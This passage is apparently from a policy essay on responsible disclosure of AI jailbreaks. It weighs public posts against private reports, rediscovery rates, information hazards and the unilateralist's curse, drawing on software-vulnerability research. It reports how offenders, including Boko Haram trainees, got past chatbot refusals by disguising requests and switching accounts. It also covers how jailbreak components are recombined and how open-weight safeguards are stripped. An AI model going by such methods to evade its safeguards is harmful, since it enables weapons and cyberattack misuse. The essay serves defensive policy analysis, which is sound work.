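When the fix takes 30 days, the best option is to tell all the affected developers and the governments. The paper also does some good, but the post is much worse than silence. When the fix takes one day, the post is the best option instead of the worst. The post does more good than harm if the fix arrives within 2.8 days, and the paper does if it arrives within 40 days.

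A researcher who finds an attack method doesn't have to tell everyone at the same time. A public post can cause harm only once attackers can read it, so by this reasoning a post published after the fix does no harm unless the method still works on unrepaired models. This is the basic argument for coordinated disclosure.

Telling too few people also causes problems. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it as a weapon. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely restricted the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it first appeared.

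The last column of the table covers a jailbreak that unlocks help with a pathogen. Suppose each new attacker has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing damage worth a billion points. The average damage is then 1,000 points per attacker per day instead of 1. The benefits probably don't all grow a thousandfold too, and if they did, the ranking would stay the same. A developer that closes the hole prevents the catastrophe, so the value of its fix grows with the danger. Most of what public readers gain, such as ideas for their own research or a chance to check a company's claims, is worth about as much as before. The column therefore multiplies only the benefits to developers and governments.

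Both public options now do far more harm than good, even with a fix in one day. The benefit to readers would have to be 25 times larger to match the harm from the paper, and about 360 times larger to match the harm from the post. Yet a post that is usable for one day has only about a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The researcher would almost always see nothing go wrong and might conclude that posting had been safe, although a clean record is weak evidence of safety for this kind of risk.

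Lewis and colleagues drew a similar line between two cases in biology. They thought botulinum toxin would at worst become a weapon of terror, so the benefits of faster research might justify at least limited disclosure. They thought a stronger justification was needed to publish the result of a 2001 Australian experiment, in which scientists altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. Somebody might apply the same change to smallpox, a related virus, and cause a catastrophe for civilisation.

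### Inputs that nobody can measure well

Some numbers in the sum are measurable. A developer can record how long a fix took. An experimenter could give a write-up to volunteers of different skill levels and count how many can use it, although volunteers may differ from real attackers.

The number of attackers who read a paper is much harder to find, because page views don't separate attackers from defenders. Nobody can reliably survey criminals about the methods they already have. The harm per attacker is difficult to establish even afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a rise in cyberattacks could be due to help from AI or to better detection. Benefits are no easier to measure, since a developer that strengthens a classifier after reading a paper might have done so anyway.

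The result is especially sensitive to the share of attackers who lacked the method, which the example sets at 80% for both public audiences. If that share were below about 3%, the public post would create so few new attackers that it would be the best of the four options even with a 30-day fix. Two people who agree on everything else in the table could therefore still disagree about whether to post the jailbreak.

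A rougher test may be a more honest way to make a real decision than a total. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a proposal for testing how well models resist jailbreaks, recommends considering whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. It also lists how severe the weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, whether attackers can use it at scale, and whether anyone can patch it. These criteria include much of what the total would measure, but don't require anyone to guess how many criminals read a paper.

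### Data, ideas and attention

In the sum, a reader either has a method or lacks it, but readers can also gain from a hint or from a reminder of something they already knew. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the kinds it distinguishes matter for jailbreaks.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The equivalent here is a working jailbreak prompt.

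An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared person may need only the idea, or only the knowledge that something is possible. A paper that describes a type of jailbreak but leaves out the prompts removes most of the data hazard, but the idea hazard remains for skilled readers. Even an announcement that someone has found a universal jailbreak for a supposedly resistant model could persuade others that looking for one is worth their time.

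An attention hazard comes from pointing at information that is already public. An attacker has many options and doesn't know which will work, so a hint can save him a long search. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 may be an example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged narrow jailbreak in cybersecurity led the US government to shut down access to the model within days of its launch. Anyone who followed the news learned which model to try and what kind of output to seek, without seeing the method. It would be hard to find out whether any attacker acted on the hint.

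A prominent post may create an attention hazard by leading more attackers to use a method that all of them could already have found. A calculation that counts only attackers who could not have found the method would put this harm at zero. A careful estimate would also count people who could have found it but would not have looked for it or recognised its value. Lewis and colleagues give an example from biology, in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

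However, almost any public warning draws some attention to a danger, so this argument could justify nearly unlimited silence. Trying to impose silence can also attract attention. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that threatens a researcher over a jailbreak may similarly convince attackers that the jailbreak is valuable. Bostrom set out only to catalogue the ways information can cause harm. He did not estimate how common these harms are or compare them with the benefits, so calling a jailbreak an information hazard doesn't show that its finder should keep it secret.

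### When several people hold the same finding

Several people may know about a jailbreak, because they worked on it together or found it separately, and any one of them can make it public.

Suppose five people hold a finding that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, and each acts on her own judgement. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them publishes it. With 20 people, that chance rises to 88%.

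Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless. The finding becomes public because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win an auction.

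The 41% depends on the five people making their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same misleading article, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, either all five misjudge the finding or none does, and the probability of publication falls back to 10%. For real researchers, the probability is probably somewhere in between, since they read many of the same papers and talk to each other.

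Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They could discuss the finding, defer to an institution or hold a vote. If the five in the example took a majority vote, the probability of a mistaken publication would fall from 41% to just under 1%, because three of them would have to be wrong at once. This figure also assumes independent errors, and a vote is much less useful if everyone has the same misconception. A vote may also be impractical, because the holders of a jailbreak may not know of each other, and a researcher who looks for them has to reveal that the jailbreak exists.

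The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something useful. If a beneficial publication needs the agreement of five parties, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Confidentiality agreements can give one party this power. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's private reward programme for reporting jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing them without the company's express consent, even after a fix. Such a rule can prevent hasty publication, but it can also keep a useful finding secret indefinitely.

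### Objections to the curse

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that many advances came from people who ignored what most of their contemporaries thought. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that a vote could include people outside the group, who might have supported Ellsberg.

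*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the objection further. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and ordinary conformity already discourage people from acting alone, so a further principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. The post accepts that weapons technology calls for special caution, but argues that people widely understand the danger and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor part of it. That seems too confident for jailbreaks, because researchers do post them publicly, often with good intentions, and disagree about the danger.

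A commenter on the post objects, perhaps more persuasively, that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, when many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Jailbreaks raise the same doubt, because a developer may want to avoid embarrassment and a researcher may want attention. A vote among people with such interests could be worse than one disinterested person's judgement.

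*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* raises a different objection, based on game theory. It applies earlier work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to show that rational people who care only about the outcome would not all publish whenever their own impression was favourable. A holder's decision matters only if nobody else publishes, and the others' restraint is evidence that they judged the finding dangerous, so she should require a stronger case before acting. Bostrom and colleagues accept this reasoning and calculate how much stronger the case should be. In one version of their model, where 1 is the typical size of an error, a person who would act on any estimate above zero if she were the only one deciding should require an estimate of 0.54 if there are two people and 1 if there are four. They doubt that people can usually make such calculations in practice, which seems right, but a researcher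 can still require a stronger case without calculating exactly how strong.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often manage the problem already. A chemist who proposes a doubtful drug candidate does little harm, because later trials exist to find side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and in 2016 he placed future AI in all three. Monitoring and software patches may still limit the damage from a mistakenly posted jailbreak that unlocks ordinary malware, but there are far fewer protections against disaster if the jailbreak unlocks help with a pathogen.

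On balance, the unilateralist's curse is a good reason to consult others before publishing, at least for serious jailbreaks. Ellsberg's case is a poor guide to these, because delaying publication by a few weeks usually does little harm. A researcher who wrongly waits can still publish later, but nobody can take back a prompt that attackers have copied. The argument doesn't support giving the developer a permanent veto, since the developer has its own reputation to protect and could wrongly block publication. An embargo with a fixed end date gives the researcher time to find out whether she is underestimating the risk compared with others, without letting the company silence her forever.

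## Whether attackers would have the method anyway

Researchers who post a jailbreak often defend doing so by saying that attackers already know it. If that is true, the post does little harm. In the invented example with four audiences, posting could be the best choice or the worst, depending on the share of attackers who lacked the method.

The claim that "attackers already know" can mean three different things. Attackers may have this exact method, they may be able to find another that works as well, or they may not need a jailbreak because some other model will give them the same output. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a forum full of old jailbreaks shows that attackers have many methods to try, but not that those methods still work or that attackers have the one a researcher just found.

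### How often two people find the same flaw

The best measurements of rediscovery come from software. An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw can keep it secret and use it for spying, but if a rival finds the same flaw, the secrecy leaves the agency's own citizens exposed. Governments therefore have a reason to care how often this happens, and two American studies from 2017 tried to measure it.

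Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. The data came from a private research group and covered 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock. Over the full 14 years, they found and disclosed 40%. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group first found the flaw, although a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months.

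Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rates in *Taking Stock*. They collected more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Developers had rated nearly all of them high or critical. Of the flaws collected, 12.7% had reports from at least two different parties.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
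| Source of the flaws | One skilled private group | Reports to the developers of four products |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider discloses a flaw that the group held | Two different parties report the same flaw before it becomes public |
| Rate after about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate after a year | 5.76% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in who was searching and where. The private group looked for flaws it could use in attacks, and about 60% of those it held were in software whose code is not public. People who report flaws to companies may look in other places and use other techniques. Automatic testing, for instance, often finds different flaws than an expert finds by hand. Herr and colleagues compared reporters with each other, many of whom were searching the same open-source programs,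 sometimes with the same tools. One of the two parties could be Google's own automatic testing system.

Neither rate is exactly the one a researcher with a jailbreak needs. Criminals who find a flaw don't report it, and reports mostly stop once a patch is out, so Herr and colleagues think their figures are probably too low. But some of the discoveries they counted may not have been independent, because researchers follow each other's work and search where someone has just had success. The rate also varies with severity. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told them that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next tier. Attackers may therefore be least likely to already have the most dangerous flaws.

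Both studies are evidence against the claim that attackers usually have the exact method. Even on Android, nearly four in five serious flaws had only one known finder. The rates also measure the chance that *at least one* other party finds a flaw, not how many attackers have it. If one criminal in 2,500 has found the researcher's jailbreak and tells nobody, the other 2,499 could still learn it from a public post.

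On both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report. If someone else is going to find a flaw, they tend to find it soon, so the developer has a strong reason to fix it quickly.

### Could attackers find an equivalent?

A low rediscovery rate doesn't show whether attackers could find another flaw just as good. Ablon and Bogart give two possible explanations for the small overlap they measured. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely pick the same one, in which case an attacker who never hears of one flaw will find another. Or flaws may be so hard to find that few searchers find any, and publication may then give an attacker something he would never have had.

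If attackers can easily switch to an equivalent method, publishing this one may add little danger, but repairing it also protects people very little, which weakens one of the main reasons for publishing it. Jailbreaks are a partial exception. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples, so one report may stop many equivalents at once.

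The software percentages don't apply directly to jailbreaks. Far more people can type requests to a chatbot than can analyse a browser's code, so several people may well think of the same method. The same method also tends to work on several systems. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that researchers in Italy had used a single technique to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems. A developer that runs a reward programme could measure the rediscovery rate for jailbreaks by calculating the share of reports that describe a method it already knows about.

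An early study suggests that attackers could once easily find jailbreaks online. For *"Do Anything Now"*, which first appeared in 2023, Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Some users kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded in about 95% of tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Anyone with a search engine could have found a working jailbreak during that time, so one more post would have changed little.

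Those models are now long out of date, and the newer evidence is much more mixed. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, broke known jailbreaks into components and wrote software to recombine them automatically. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models using several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models, some made from components that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. It found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

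The claim that attackers could find an equivalent is convincing for some models and doubtful for others. An attacker who misses a post about one of the weaker models has hundreds of alternatives, though he would still need to find or build them. A universal jailbreak for Fable 5, by contrast, would give him something that a large automated search had failed to produce.

Even for the strongest models, experts can do better than that search. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI also found that, for some models, a skilled jailbreaker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as its low-effort attacker. This gap weakens many arguments based on what "attackers" know, because a method that experts can find may still be new to novices, whom a finished prompt helps most.

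In software, too, knowing about a flaw doesn't by itself let someone use it. The group of specialists that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Publishing the exploit saves other specialists that time and gives non-specialists something they might never have managed to write.

### Methods that people keep to themselves

According to The Indian Express, people who discover a new jailbreak sometimes keep it secret so they can use it before AI companies close the loophole.

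Hoarding gives some support to both sides. A few attackers may already have a method that no developer has heard of, so a researcher who finds it is not the first to create the danger. But those attackers' secrecy also keeps the method from everyone else, and a public post would make it available to anyone.

If attackers already have a method and are keeping it secret, that is a much better reason to tell the developer than to tell the public. A repair by the developer stops the method from working without teaching it to thousands of other people, as a public post would. The attackers' knowledge therefore makes a private report more urgent, but it supports a public post only if the developer ignores the report or other people need the details to protect themselves.

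### What real offenders have done

In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence team published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a report on how state-backed hackers and other offenders had used Google's Gemini models. The team reported that offenders had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts rather than writing their own, and that these attempts had failed. This shows that real offenders copy public prompts. It also suggests that old public prompts may be of little use, since developers can read them too. However, a company can only count the attempts it notices, and a familiar prompt is much easier to notice than a new one.

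More capable groups have gotten past safeguards without copying a published method. In 2025, Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies. It said the hackers had disguised their purpose from the model and had succeeded against a small number of these targets. A group this skilled can develop its own methods, so a researcher's post would probably add little to what it can do.

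Barton-Cooper and Gleave give two other examples of offenders who use jailbreaks. One is Russian cybercriminals, whom they mention only in passing, without saying which jailbreak the criminals used, where it came from or what it achieved. The example is evidence that criminals want jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether publication helped them.

Their other example is Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria, for which there is much more evidence. The claim comes from a study by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives the study's title as *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* and its publication date as 10 July 2026. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the group's two main factions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI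 Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both factions used several American and Chinese chatbots to help with weapons, explosives and planning, and that both set up specialist AI units. A former commander described one unit of 23 people, according to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek report on the study.

The chatbots sometimes refused, but the former members described these refusals as manageable. They told Juelich that they often disguised their requests as legitimate projects (Aleke, 2026, *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations*). If the developer blocked an account, they moved to another.

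They had learned this from outsiders. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives linked to Islamic State visited camps and taught selected commanders how to use the models and get past their safeguards. Around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers also supplied laptops with encryption software, set up subscriptions and gave daily advice, according to ADF's *AI-Enhanced Terrorism Already Showing Up in Nigeria*. The rival faction got similar training through other contacts. Juelich thinks Islamic State has probably trained other affiliates too, because it regularly passes technical skills between them.

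Boko Haram's commanders got jailbreaks through a private network, but this doesn't prove that determined attackers will get them whether or not researchers publish them. The interviews don't establish where the trainers got their methods. The trainers may have invented them, picked them up from other extremists or copied them from public posts. Dnews reports that investigators from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, entered a forum of Islamic State supporters and found members teaching each other how to get past safeguards. A method can spread through such a forum regardless of who first discovered it.

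The study also shows that a group can have a method that most of its members don't know. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the AI tools themselves, so they passed their questions up to a commander or the AI unit, who sent back the answers. Counting the people who know a method would be misleading here, because one trained person was enough to serve many fighters. A public post would have added little to a faction that already had such a person. Publication matters more for small groups and people acting alone, who have nobody to train them.

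The interviews are weaker evidence of how well the jailbreaks worked. The former members said that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and coordinate smaller attacks, but people who have left an armed group may misremember or exaggerate, and one of them told Juelich that the models had answered everything. HSToday notes that the study did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The study also did not test the methods against the latest safeguards. Google and Anthropic responded that their models have protections designed to refuse dangerous requests, but that doesn't show whether they worked in these cases.

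None of these accounts traces a successful attack to a researcher's published jailbreak. This should make people only somewhat less worried about publication, because offenders rarely say where they learned a method, and developers are less likely to notice a successful jailbreak than a failed one.

### The same output from another model

The "anyway" argument is often strongest when an attacker who has no jailbreak for one model can get what he wants from another. If Anthropic's tests are right, another model could have produced the exploit demonstration that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, and a severity rating that ignored existing tools would have overstated that jailbreak's danger.

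Attackers could instead use a commercial model with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI estimated that finding a reliable universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and would probably cost more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

These amounts assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's own software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal. They also don't show that the model that is cheaper to attack can do everything the better-protected one can. Almost any capable model may be enough for an attacker who wants widely known information about explosives, but a model with weak safeguards doesn't help him if he wants an exploit that only one or two other models can write.

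The other alternative is an open-weight model, whose safeguards have become much easier to remove. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told The Indian Express that removing them was very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. His company sells protection against such risks, so he has a reason to stress how easy it is. Large models still need expensive hardware, which an attacker would have to buy or rent.

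A jailbreak for a closed model adds little if open-weight models can already produce the same output. If they can't, attackers without a jailbreak have to wait until open models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that open models were about four to eight months behind closed ones, which is in line with Schneier's estimate. The institute's estimate is for general ability, and the delay could be shorter or longer for a particular skill, such as writing exploits or planning work with a pathogen. A researcher deciding whether to post a jailbreak needs to know the delay for the relevant skill.

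### How much time a post gives attackers

Taken together, the three claims suggest a more useful way to think about a post's effect. If attackers would eventually have got the output anyway, the post doesn't create a permanent new ability. It gives them the output earlier, and the extra time ends when the first of these things happens:

- the developer fixes the jailbreak
- the attacker would have found this method or an equivalent himself
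- another model that he can use becomes able to produce the same output

Suppose open-weight models will match a restricted output in 180 days. The other numbers in this table are invented too.

| Case | Developer's fix | Attacker's own discovery | Matching open model | Extra time from the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, quick fix | 30 days | Never | 180 days | 30 days |
| Novice, no fix | Never | Never | 180 days | 180 days |
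| Expert, quick fix | 30 days | 10 days | 180 days | 10 days |
| Output already available elsewhere | 30 days | Never | 0 days | None |

In the first row, it makes no difference whether open-weight models are six months or two years behind, because the developer's fix comes first. People who call a post harmless because open models will soon catch up are therefore relying on the wrong number. Their argument works well if open models have already caught up, as in the last row. Otherwise, the lag limits the harm only from jailbreaks that the developer is slow to fix.

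The table also counts every day equally, but some harms last much longer than the extra time. An intruder who has an exploit for 30 days may steal data that its owner can never make secret again. Someone who obtains instructions for a dangerous pathogen can keep them after the developer fixes the jailbreak.

### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

Delaying attackers by a few months sometimes achieves little, because a patient organisation can wait. Islamic State's trainers worked with Boko Haram over about two years, and a group that committed would probably still want a restricted output six months later. If defenders do nothing with the extra time, they will be just as exposed when it runs out.

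In software, though, a few months may be enough for defenders. If they find and patch a flaw before attackers have a model that can exploit it, the patch still protects them after attackers catch up. OpenAI's subsidy for defenders relies on this idea, since the company wants them to use the $1 billion within six months. A jailbreak that gives attackers the same model during those months would remove much of the benefit.

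In biology, defenders are less likely to turn a short delay into lasting protection, because six months is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. But a delay is still valuable because fewer people can cause a pandemic while it lasts. If attackers having a certain output creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, keeping it from them for six months avoids a risk of about 0.5%. That is a large benefit when the outcome is so severe, even if attackers eventually get the output.

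Judging one jailbreak at a time also understates the value of delay. A single post may give attackers one output only a month or two before they would have had it anyway. But developers keep releasing more capable models, and if researchers routinely posted working jailbreaks for each one, attackers would get every new ability almost as soon as it existed. Routinely waiting for a fix would keep attackers some months behind and give defenders that head start with each new model.

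## Whether defenders can act on what is published

A public jailbreak helps attackers only until the developer repairs the safeguard, and people who publish jailbreaks often argue that publication speeds up the repair. There is little direct evidence on whether it does, but researchers have studied the same question for software flaws since the early 2000s.

### What disclosure did to software companies and attackers

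Companies seem to patch flaws faster once they become public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how disclosure affects the time a company takes to release a patch. An early version of the study used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. According to *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), that version concluded that early disclosure led companies to release patches earlier. Companies were also quicker to patch the flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed.

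The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that looked at the same team's data, dates the data to 2001–2003. The study therefore supports Schneier's claim that publicity makes companies act, but only for companies of that period. CERT/CC also tends to contact a company before publishing, so its better results may be due as much to the private warning as to the publicity.

Attackers respond to disclosure as well. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang measured this with 14 honeypots, which are computers that nobody uses for real work, so anyone trying to get into them is probably an attacker. They picked 328 flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. During that time, some of the flaws went from secret to public, and vendors patched others.

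When a flaw became public without a patch, attacks rose by 0.74 per machine per day compared with flaws that stayed secret. When a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell by 0.48. But a regression on the same data put the rise from publication at only 0.11, and in it patched flaws attracted more attacks than public, unpatched ones. The study is fairly good evidence that publication attracts attacks, but it leaves the effect of a patch unclear. Only 44 of the flaws drew any attacks, and the honeypots recorded attempted attacks but did not measure damage.

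On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was published if there was no patch, and 16 days after if a patch was released at the same time. The researchers think that attackers learn about the flaw from the patch. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the flaw was.

The largest study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared flaws that were disclosed to everyone immediately with flaws that were first disclosed only to the vendor or security companies. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Temple University course notes date the alerts to 2006 and 2007. After immediate disclosure, attacks began sooner, reached more of the firms and ended sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same.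 An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found a slightly lower total. It also used 960 clients of one security company, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

In a post for LSE Business Review, the two researchers wrote that their results don't necessarily favour limited disclosure. Attackers abandon a flaw when it stops working, so an earlier end to the attacks suggests that firms protected themselves sooner. This is a fair reading, but the same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, because an attack in the first week is more likely to hit an unprotected machine. Immediate disclosure also sped up attacks most when many other flaws were coming out, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overworked security teams.

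### Exploit code before and after the patch

Working code is more useful to an attacker than a warning that a flaw exists. The Cyentia Institute, a research company, and Kenna Security, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, studied 473 flaws that became public in 2019 and were exploited. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* reports that attackers got an average head start of 47 days when exploit code came out before the patch. A later report, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, puts the figure at 98 days.

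Early exploit code didn't make companies fix their systems faster either. According to Kenna's announcement, carried by TMCnet (2020), security teams took longer to deal with these flaws, even once there was a patch. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosure makes companies act faster, but they studied the vendors who write patches, whereas Kenna and Cyentia studied the customers who install them. Both findings can be true, because publicity can embarrass a vendor into working faster but doesn't give its customers more staff.

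These comparisons don't prove that early code causes early attacks. A researcher may publish code because a vendor has ignored her or because attacks have already begun, and such flaws might have led to harmful attacks even without the code. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* adds that the code may help defenders notice attacks they would otherwise have missed, so some of the 47 days could reflect earlier detection.

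Published exploit code probably helps defenders detect attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes software that turns public exploit code into rules for finding traces of an attack in a computer's logs. The software was tested on 45 flaws, 37 of which already had at least one published detection rule. For 33 of those 37, exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared. Defenders who could convert the code automatically might therefore have started looking for intruders about three weeks sooner.

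Public exploit code is also an imperfect predictor of attacks. Cyentia Institute found public exploit code for 6.5% of flaws published since 2017 and real attacks on 3.7%, with 1.3% in both groups. Attackers therefore used about 20% of the flaws that had public code (1.3 ÷ 6.5), compared with about 2.6% of the rest. Yet nearly two thirds of the flaws they used had no public code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) likewise says that many attacks rely on code that is never published.

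The software studies support telling the vendor first, threatening to publish if the vendor doesn't act, and holding back exploit code until there is a patch. The case against publishing code afterwards is weaker, because by then defenders can install the patch and use the code to look for intruders. Much of this evidence is around twenty years old and none of it is experimental, so the size of the effects is much less certain than their direction.

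### What it means to fix a jailbreak

Repairing a model usually makes the dangerous ability harder to reach but does not remove it, whereas a good software patch removes the fault.

The developer can retrain the model to refuse requests that use the new jailbreak, but then has to check that the model still performs well on ordinary tasks. Training or adjusting a classifier is often quicker and leaves the model unchanged, but a stricter classifier also blocks more honest users, as Anthropic's new one for Fable 5 did. The developer can also suspend the accounts that used the jailbreak, but anyone else who has the method can still use it.

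Developers use examples to train classifiers and to train models to refuse. If the examples are too alike, the safeguard may learn to recognise their wording but not the technique behind them. The developer can then truthfully say that it has blocked the published prompt, but a reworded version may still succeed.

Suppose a repair stops the original prompt completely, but each new variation still has a 20% chance of working. An attacker who tries ten variations has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. If the developer suspends the attacker's account after three attempts, the chance falls to 49%, at least until the attacker opens another account. A low success rate per attempt therefore doesn't show that a jailbreak is fixed, and the developer also needs to limit how many times someone can try.

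### Can developers fix jailbreaks quickly?

Google thinks jailbreaks need long-term work, so it does not run a disclosure programme for them and relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this view, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

*Rapid Response* (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each one soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a safeguard that withstands everything in advance. The researchers gave a defence a few successful examples of one jailbreak strategy and measured how often new attempts got through. Some attempts used the same strategy, and others used altered versions of it to imitate attackers who adapt after a repair.

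Researchers compared five defences, using software to generate many similar jailbreaks from the few that each defence had seen. Their paper calls this step "jailbreak proliferation", but the new examples go only to the developer, as training material. Most of the defences improved as they saw more examples. The strongest defence also gained the most when the researchers put more resources into generating new ones.

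This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can help a great deal. It is less convincing evidence that a repair will last, because real attackers can keep adapting after each repair, whereas a benchmark has a limited set of variations. The paper also predates current models and safeguards by almost two years.

Google and its critics may mean different things by "a fix". Making a model resist jailbreaks in general is probably a long research problem. Blocking one known jailbreak and its close variants can be much faster, and people who report a jailbreak usually want this kind of fix. FAR.AI's search shows why both matter. If a model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks, its developer can fix the reported one in a day and still leave the model badly protected.

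If Google is right that repairs take a long time, I would expect it to want reports earlier so it could start sooner. Slow repairs also make public posts more dangerous, as in the invented example with four audiences.

The rapid-response method also lets a developer block a jailbreak when little about it has been published. The defence can't block a jailbreak that nobody has noticed, so an outside researcher who finds one can help a great deal. But the developer needs only a few working examples, which the researcher can send privately.

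### Who can do something with the warning

When someone publishes a flaw in widely used software, thousands of administrators whose own systems are at risk can act on it. They can install the patch, switch off the affected feature if there is no patch yet, or check whether anyone has already broken in.

The potential victims of a jailbreak usually can't act on its publication. If the jailbreak unlocks exploit code, the next target may be a hospital that has never used the model, and its administrators can't learn from the prompt which of their systems to repair. If it unlocks help with a pathogen, the potential victims are the general public, who can do even less.

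| | Flaw in installed software | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repair it | The vendor writes a patch and each administrator installs it | The developer | Anyone who runs a copy can protect that copy |
| What other people can do | Switch off the feature, restrict access, look for intruders | Very little | Stop using an unprotected service |
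| Who stays exposed after a repair | People with unpatched machines | Nobody, if the repair works | Everyone, because attackers keep their own copies |

The ease of repairing a hosted model weakens the case for publication, because only one organisation needs the details.

Open-weight models are closer to ordinary software. Many companies may run copies of the same model for their customers, and no researcher could contact all of them privately. A public warning could lead some of them to add a classifier, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who runs his own copy.

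### Buyers, regulators and slow developers

People who can't fix a model may still have good reasons to know about its jailbreaks. A company choosing between two models would want to know which is easier to misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that better disclosure would also give regulators and the public an independent source of facts about a model's security and a basis for requiring fixes by a deadline.

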